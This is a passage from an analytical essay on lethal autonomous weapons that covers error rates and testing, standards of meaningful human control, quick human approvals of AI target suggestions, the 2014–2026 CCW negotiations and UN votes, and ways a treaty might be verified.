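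Schmitt and Thurnher give examples of human error. In 1994, two American fighter pilots flew past a pair of American helicopters over northern Iraq for a close look, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes believed an Iranian airliner was diving towards them, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. This is a narrower claim than Kahn and colleagues make about the Vincennes, but it still shows people overriding good data under stress.

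These cases show that people make terrible mistakes, but they don't show that an autonomous weapon would make fewer. The crew of the Vincennes might have done better with a clearer display. Much of what Arkin wants also comes from removing the soldier from danger, which a remotely piloted drone already does while leaving the decision to her. Human Rights Watch argues that a lack of emotion can be dangerous, because soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people and a dictator's robots would not refuse. Schmitt and Thurnher respond that emotion drove people to atrocities in Rwanda and the Balkans. Both points are true, but neither shows which effect is larger.

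To test Arkin's claim, researchers would have to compare people and machines in the same encounters and count how often each attacked a civilian or spared a fighter. They would also have to consider where the weapon would operate. Suppose software classifies gun trucks and civilian vehicles correctly 99 percent of the time. The table gives the expected results in two invented places, assuming the munitions examine every vehicle once.

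| Place | Gun trucks | Civilian vehicles | Gun trucks attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desert road | 20 | 5 | 19.8 | 0.05 |
| Town on market day | 20 | 980 | 19.8 | 9.8 |

With the same software, almost every vehicle attacked in the desert is a gun truck, but a third of those attacked in the town belong to civilians. A commander who knows only that the software is 99 percent accurate therefore doesn't know whether she can use it.

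An error rate of one in 1,000 would reduce the expected mistakes in the town to about one. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher, testers would have to run the system on about 3,000 civilian vehicles in a row without a mistake. The tests would also have to resemble wartime conditions, because an enemy can paint a truck, cover the gun or tow a decoy, and testers learn little from a clear day on a test range about how the system would handle these tricks.

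Weapons that keep learning make the problem worse. Most AI systems stop learning before they are deployed, according to Homeland Security Newswire. A system that continues to update itself may behave differently after a month of combat, and the enemy can feed it misleading data. The 3,000 tests would then no longer show how the weapon behaves. The ICRC considers weapons that change in this way after activation likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and it would require a new legal review whenever learning altered how a weapon selects or attacks targets.

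The ICRC also objects that commanders could predict how some complex swarms will behave only in terms of probabilities. That alone is not a reason to condemn them, since artillery officers have always worked with probabilities of where a shell will land. The danger comes when conditions change and nobody knows the probabilities anymore. A state could easily avoid part of this danger by freezing the software before each mission, but the swarm would then be less able to adapt.

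### What meaningful human control requires

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the rule on weapons reviews, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. The group wanted to rule out both weapons that attack without any human involvement and cases where a person presses a button whenever a light comes on. It later explained that control depends on predictable technology, accurate information for the user, an opportunity to intervene in time, and someone who is accountable.

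The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account of human control in 2018, with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the commander would want to spare a truck with children in the back, the munition must be able to detect the children and hold its fire. The second, tracing, requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and accept moral responsibility for its effects. Tracing would fail if only the engineers knew the munition's weaknesses and only the commander knew its mission.

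A weapon could meet both conditions with no one steering it, and a remote-controlled drone could fail to if its pilot relied on a faulty picture she had no way to question. This makes the account more useful than counting the humans in the loop. But it doesn't specify how many reasons a weapon must respond to, or how well the responsible person must understand it, so two governments could apply it in good faith and disagree.

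Limits on targets, area and time make the standard more practical because they reduce what the commander has to foresee, even if the software is no better. A commander has fewer possible targets to account for when a munition may attack only tanks than when it may attack any armed vehicle. If the munition can search up to one kilometre from a chosen point, the commander must know what is happening in about 3 square kilometres, compared with about 314 if it can search up to ten kilometres. A shorter flight also leaves less time for a school bus to enter the area.

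The American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" has some of the same aims. The directive's 2012 version required users to apply appropriate care and obey the law of war. It generally permitted human-supervised weapons for defending bases and vehicles against sudden attack, but this permission did not cover weapons that select humans as targets. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 requires military AI to be controllable. Bondar and Mande of CSIS describe controllability as the ability to monitor outcomes and take corrective action.

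The two standards differ mainly in how much the word "appropriate" leaves open. If the commander sends her munition after tanks in the desert for 20 minutes, she probably meets both. If she lets it search a populated district for gun trucks for six hours, she would fail the standard of meaningful human control, because she could not foresee or limit the individual attacks. She might still meet the American standard if senior officials had judged that level of human involvement appropriate. This flexibility has a legitimate purpose, since a ship's defence against missiles needs different rules from a drone over a town. It also lets the department using the weapon decide whether its own control is sufficient.

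### Twenty seconds

Discussions of both standards usually start with autonomous weapons, so a system that requires human approval can fall outside them. The ICRC's 2026 paper leaves out decision-support software, and Directive 3000.09 does not cover software that only recommends targets. Yet the Israeli officer who described 20-second checks of Lavender's suggestions may have exercised less judgment than a commander who spends an hour setting limits for an autonomous munition.

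How much time a person needs to review an attack depends on what he has to judge. The operator of a ship's gun may have only a few seconds to stop it from firing at an incoming missile, but very little else approaches a warship at that speed, and the crew decided beforehand what the gun may attack. A man at home looks like many other men, and whether he is a fighter depends on evidence that the officer can't examine in 20 seconds. Twenty seconds is enough only if other analysts have already checked the evidence and the officer has good reason to rely on them.

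If nobody had done that work, the officer's approval would not meet the standard of meaningful human control. It would not track reasons, because checking that the target was a man could hardly have revealed that he was a civilian, and the officer would not have understood how the software reached its recommendation. The American standard is less clear, but the check would be hard to call appropriate when a longer one was possible. The approval would violate the rule on precautions more directly, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and a person sleeping at home rarely has to be attacked within the minute.

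An investigator could therefore ask what the officer was able to see, whether he had time to look at it, and how often he rejected a suggestion. An officer who approves every suggestion might have excellent software, or he might be unable to refuse because his superiors count the targets he approves.

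## What the negotiations on autonomous weapons have produced

Governments have argued since 2014 over whether international law should require human control of weapons. Most of the talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 the convention's members agreed to spend two more years writing a document on autonomous weapons that may or may not be binding.

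### One objection is enough

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Its restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Each party chooses which protocols to join, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would bind only the states that accepted it.

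The parties decide by consensus, so any state can stop the other 127 from adopting a protocol, even though it would never have to join the protocol itself. It may have good reason to object, because a protocol would make the weapons less respectable, and allies and customers who had joined might refuse to buy them. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, an Associated Press report, points out that the rule pushes any deal towards terms weak enough for every party to accept.

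Consensus also has an advantage, because military powers are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, Russia's delegate said in September 2026 that the CCW was the best possible platform for the subject and that talks elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia may prefer the CCW because it has a veto there but not in the UN General Assembly.

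The convention sometimes barely functions. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reports that the parties skipped the general debate at their 2025 annual meeting and finished in 31 minutes.

### From eleven principles to a draft

Experts held informal meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records that the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in December 2016. Any party can take part in the group and block its reports.

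In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. Under these principles, international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for using them because accountability cannot pass to a machine. States should review new weapons and guard against hacking and theft, and the technology should not be described as if it were human. None of the principles bans a weapon or specifies how much control a person must have over one.

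Forty countries wanted new law by the review conference in December 2021. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking it. The United States proposed a voluntary code of conduct, which attracted little support. *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*, a report in the German magazine Stern, says the parties agreed only to recognise the 2019 principles and send the matter back to the experts.

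The talks became more concrete after November 2023, when the parties told the group to write the "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, circulated a draft and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings spread across three years. In September 2025, 42 states jointly called his draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*. By August 2026, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, a narrow majority.

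### What the elements contain

The group adopted its elements by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft from December 2025, described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The Pentagon's definition requires only selecting and engaging. Because the draft also requires identifying, a state might argue that its drone falls outside the draft's definition if people identified the enemy vehicles beforehand and the drone only chose among them. Delegates changed the text again in the last days, and a campaigner told Reuters that they had substantially diluted it, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

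In den Bosch told the parties that the elements also cover prohibitions and restrictions under humanitarian law, human judgment and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and accountability. The restrictions apply to weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Using such weapons is already unlawful, so these provisions would mostly confirm existing duties.

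The elements omit both bans that the ICRC wants, one on autonomous weapons that target people and one on unpredictable autonomous weapons. *AI 살상무기, 투명하게 고약한 러시아와 매끄러운 궤변 미국*, a critical eyewitness account in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, reports the ICRC's complaint that a proposal for the second ban had disappeared despite overwhelming support.

Human Rights Watch blames Russia, the United States and some other states for several deletions from the text. The final version no longer mentions design and development, so it covers less of what a state must do before a weapon reaches its forces. It refers to humanitarian law instead of all international law, which excludes the human rights rules that govern policing. It also omits ethics and four technical standards: predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Traceability would have helped investigators reconstruct an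 attack such as the one in Zaporizhzhia.

The chair's account suggests that the text partly keeps the idea of predictability. He said the measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects. But the states that accepted the text disagree about what it requires. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate stated that the references to "control and human judgment" create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control. How much control a person must have therefore remains unsettled, as does whether the elements should become law.

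### What governments want, and why

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort to start treaty negotiations. Austria's delegate argued in September that without common rules, many national interpretations would undermine the law, and that technology was advancing too quickly for further open-ended discussion. He said the elements were well below Austria's expectations but good enough to negotiate on. The seven countries also insist that people must not hand responsibility for the use of force to a machine.

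The United States wants a non-binding document. In a paper of 4 November described by OhmyNews, it made three arguments:

- Nobody has established that autonomous weapons need new prohibitions.
- Autonomous functions can reduce harm to civilians.
- A treaty that binds only some states would fragment the law.

The second argument is plausible for some weapons but untested. The third is stronger, because a treaty without the main military powers would leave most of the relevant weapons unregulated. But it is less persuasive coming from a state that could reduce the fragmentation by joining. Reuters reported that the United States also sought flexibility on human judgment in the September text, which is consistent with the Pentagon's own loose standard.

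Russia's reasons are similar. Its delegate said that humanitarian law already applies fully, that autonomous weapons have big advantages in complying with it, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Россия, США и Израиль выступили против запрета «роботов-убийц»* that Russia, the United States and Israel considered the demands for a protocol premature and excessive. Israel has long argued in Geneva that existing law is sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. India has also called a binding treaty premature and wants the subject to stay in the CCW.

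China sounds more favourable, and campaigners counted it among the supporters of a binding treaty in November 2026, but its support depends on a narrow definition. In papers from 2018 and 2022, China described the weapons it would ban as having all five of these features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the mission, cannot be stopped once they start, have indiscriminate effects, and learn by themselves in ways that exceed human expectations. A loitering munition with an abort button would fall outside this ban, even if it chose its own targets. Few commanders would want a weapon with all five features, so China could accept such a ban and continue with its drone swarms. In 2021, Human Rights Watch noted that China supported new law covering only the use of these weapons, which would leave states free to develop and build them.

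Ukraine supported a protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of The Guardian's reporting. A protocol like the one the ICRC proposes might still allow much of what Ukraine's drones do behind the front, which could explain why a government discussing whether to loosen its own ban would consider one. Ukraine also risks little by supporting a protocol while Russia is certain to object.

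Other states take positions in between. Turkey told the expert group that its work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. Britain praised the elements and asked for a mandate with broad support, but did not say it wanted a treaty.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 for a conference they hold every five years. Russia spoke first and blocked the agenda because it objected to letting observers, including the ICRC, campaigners and the European Union, speak. OhmyNews reports that Russia objected mainly to the EU, which it accused of using speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, decided that observers could speak only after all the parties had finished and that the UN would not broadcast the sessions.

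The seven treaty advocates proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a protocol. The American paper instead proposed five more years of expert talks, ten days a year, with a non-binding draft in 2029 and a final report in 2031.

Midway through the week, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. *Portugal e mais 97 países apoiam tratado que limite armas autónomas* (dnoticias.pt, 2026) names Brazil, Mexico, China, France and Italy among the 98. The campaign considered the positions of Spain, India, Morocco, Turkey and Canada unclear. It listed Russia, Poland and Japan as wanting discussions to continue without negotiations.

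Such counts depend on what campaigners accept as support. The Guardian's account, relayed in Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, lists France, Germany, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the states that opposed a binding law. France may have been willing to negotiate without promising to accept the result, or one of the lists may be wrong. In 2025 campaigners claimed more than 120 supporters worldwide. Even if 98 is somewhat too high, a clear majority of the parties wanted to negotiate.

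The talks ended just before five in the morning on 21 November. According to *Países abrem caminho para acordo global sobre a regulamentação de armas autônomas*, an AFP report published in Portuguese by Jovem Pan, delegates spent much of the final evening with the Russian representative during what was supposed to be a short break, and 15 of them later talked on a staircase. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told reporters that some countries had the power and others had the majority. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the Americans had sought wording that everyone could accept.

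As a result, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to produce an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it should recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to make it a binding protocol. A News reports that the procedural disputes also kept the parties from formally reviewing the convention's existing protocols.

### "Negotiate" and "elaborate"

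Thöni told AFP that some countries rejected the word "negotiate" but accepted "elaborate". The next table compares press descriptions of the new mandate with the official wording of the previous two (United Nations, 2022, 2025).

| Year | What the parties told the expert group to do |
| --- | --- |
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "further consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
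| 2026 | Elaborate an instrument by consensus and recommend its legal form |

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. According to A News, she stressed that the path to binding law remained open. The table gives some support for her view, since the group's task has advanced from measures to elements and now to a whole instrument, with a deadline three years earlier than the Americans proposed.

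The ICRC called the conference a missed opportunity. It had wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, according to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026). Stop Killer Robots said the mandate offered no clear path to a treaty. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, an advocacy group, said it put off the problem for two more years. The group must still reach consensus on the text and its legal form, so the United States or Russia can block a protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026.

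The verb "elaborate" probably matters less than the argument over it suggests. The CCW's 2021 mandate also used it and produced no instrument, but a committee that the General Assembly set up in 2019 to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime completed a binding treaty in 2024. The difference is that the Assembly named a convention from the start, whereas the CCW's new mandate refers only to an instrument.

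The mandate's emphasis on applying humanitarian law may also favour the opponents of a treaty. Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough, and they could accept an instrument that only explains it. Thöni told AFP that the talks should go further and determine which weapons the law prohibits and which it allows under restrictions. A treaty seems unlikely because nothing has weakened the veto, but the group may still produce a more precise text than the elements.

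### Votes in New York

The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly usually votes some weeks later.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
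| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |
| 2026 | 163 for | — |

The 2026 figure is the ICRC's October count of the committee vote. Attendance differs between the committee and Assembly votes, so the comparable figure from the previous year is the committee's 156, not the Assembly's 164. Support therefore rose by seven, returning to roughly its 2023 level.

The more important change is in which countries vote against the resolutions. India voted against the first one, in 2023, and China abstained. In 2024 the only opponents were Belarus, North Korea and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The United States voted in favour in both years, but in 2025 it joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in voting against.

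Voting for these General Assembly resolutions does not commit a country to joining a treaty. South Korea, for example, voted for the 2025 resolution but preferred a non-binding document in Geneva. The resolutions are not binding, but the 2024 resolution led to the Assembly's first meeting on autonomous weapons, which 96 countries attended in May 2025.

The UN General Assembly could also open treaty negotiations by majority vote. Before the November conference, Stop Killer Robots named the Assembly as an alternative to the CCW. States negotiated the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons under the Assembly's authority, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

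### Voluntary promises

Some governments have tried to agree on good practice without a treaty. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which 58 states, not including Russia, China or India, had endorsed by late 2024. They promise to review weapons for legality, test systems for their intended uses, train staff to resist automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the final one left that out. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that principle outside the declaration in November 2024.

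The declaration is more specific than the 2019 principles, because a ministry could check whether it had tested a system or trained its staff. But no outside body verifies compliance, and a state that breaks a promise faces no penalty. The Pentagon cut back its independent testing office in 2025, two years after the United States urged other countries to test their systems carefully.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a second series of talks, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in February 2023. At Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a more detailed blueprint, but China did not. Only 35 of the 85 states at the third summit, in A Coruña in February 2026, endorsed its final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Voluntary texts like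 these are meant to attract states that refuse treaties, but the latest one lacks the endorsement of the two countries that matter most to the competition in military AI.

### Lasers and landmines

Earlier weapons treaties offer some evidence on whether limits can survive competition. In October 1995 the CCW's parties banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Armies were close to using them. The United States had developed a rifle-mounted laser, which the Pentagon cancelled that month, and a Chinese company was offering a blinding laser for sale. The ban has held for three decades, although the protocol includes no inspections.

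Armies gave up little by accepting the protocol's ban on blinding lasers. They can still use lasers to measure distances or damage an enemy's sensors, and a soldier who can blind an enemy can usually shoot him instead. Many people also find deliberate, permanent blinding repulsive. Few armies therefore had a reason to cheat, and the lack of inspections did not matter much.

Anti-personnel mines were hard to give up because they are cheap and can slow an attacker when a defender has too few soldiers to watch a whole front. In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) failed to agree on a ban. Canada then led negotiations outside the convention among states that were willing to ban the mines, and they signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. More than 160 states joined it, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel did not. Norway led a similar process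 that banned cluster munitions in 2008.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine ban treaty. All five border Russia, which never accepted the ban and lays mines in Ukraine. Ukraine, also a member, announced that it was suspending its participation, because the treaty does not let a country at war withdraw until the conflict ends. These governments acted because they had concluded that they might need mines, not because they had come to think mines were less cruel.

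Despite the withdrawals, most members have stayed in the mine treaty, and they have destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. But states seem to keep to a weapons ban most easily when they do not expect to fight an enemy that has refused to join it. That is a serious problem for a treaty on autonomous weapons, because the countries most interested in these weapons expect to fight a well-armed rival.

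Autonomous weapons resemble mines more than blinding lasers in their military value, because armies badly need drones that can finish an attack despite jamming. Public revulsion is also less focused than with mines, because a mine victim's injury can be traced to a mine, whereas most people killed by drones die in attacks where the role of software is unclear. According to a UN report cited by Mother Jones, drone strikes caused more than 80 percent of the 1,390 civilian casualties in Sudan in the first half of 2026. Some of those drones were semi-autonomous, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not have covered them.

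A ban limited to weapons whose behaviour commanders cannot predict could do better than a broader one, because commanders have little use for such weapons. It could survive military competition much as the ban on blinding lasers has. It would not cover most of the drones used in Ukraine. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have more effect and a stronger moral appeal, but soldiers on foot are among the main targets of small drones, so an army under pressure would be tempted to cheat.

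### How to inspect a line of code

Cheating on a treaty limiting autonomous weapons would be hard to detect. Satellites can photograph missile silos, and inspectors can count the mines in a warehouse. But a loitering munition that waits for an operator's approval can have the same airframe, camera and processor as one that does not. The difference may be a single setting, which a technician could change after the inspectors had left. Few armies would let inspectors read the software, because they would learn how to fool it. Even full access to the software would not reveal exactly how a program trained by machine learning will choose its targets.

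In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed verifying attacks instead of weapons. For each attack, a state would store a record that included the sensor picture and the operator's command. It would give an international body only a short code calculated from the record, known as a hash. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash, so the state would keep its secrets. If the body later questioned the attack, the state would hand over the record and inspectors would recalculate the hash. Changing even one character would produce a different hash, so they could tell whether anyone had altered the record.

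The scheme would make it difficult to invent an operator months after a disputed strike. It would not stop a state from faking the record at the time or leaving an attack out. It also could not show whether the operator had enough time to judge the target, so an officer who approved a strike after 20 seconds might produce a valid record.

Other proposals rely on limits that outsiders can check. A treaty could restrict where states use autonomous weapons or how long the weapons may fly, and investigators could compare flight paths and wreckage with those limits. They would discover some violations only after an attack, but they would not need access to secret software.

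Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre have suggested a more modest agreement between rivals, modelled on the 1972 accord in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would avoid dangerous manoeuvres near each other. States could agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, and each side could watch whether the other's machines complied. Such an agreement would address accidental clashes but would do nothing to keep people in control of attacks during a war. Its practical advantage is that neither side would have to give up a weapon or trust the other's account of its code.
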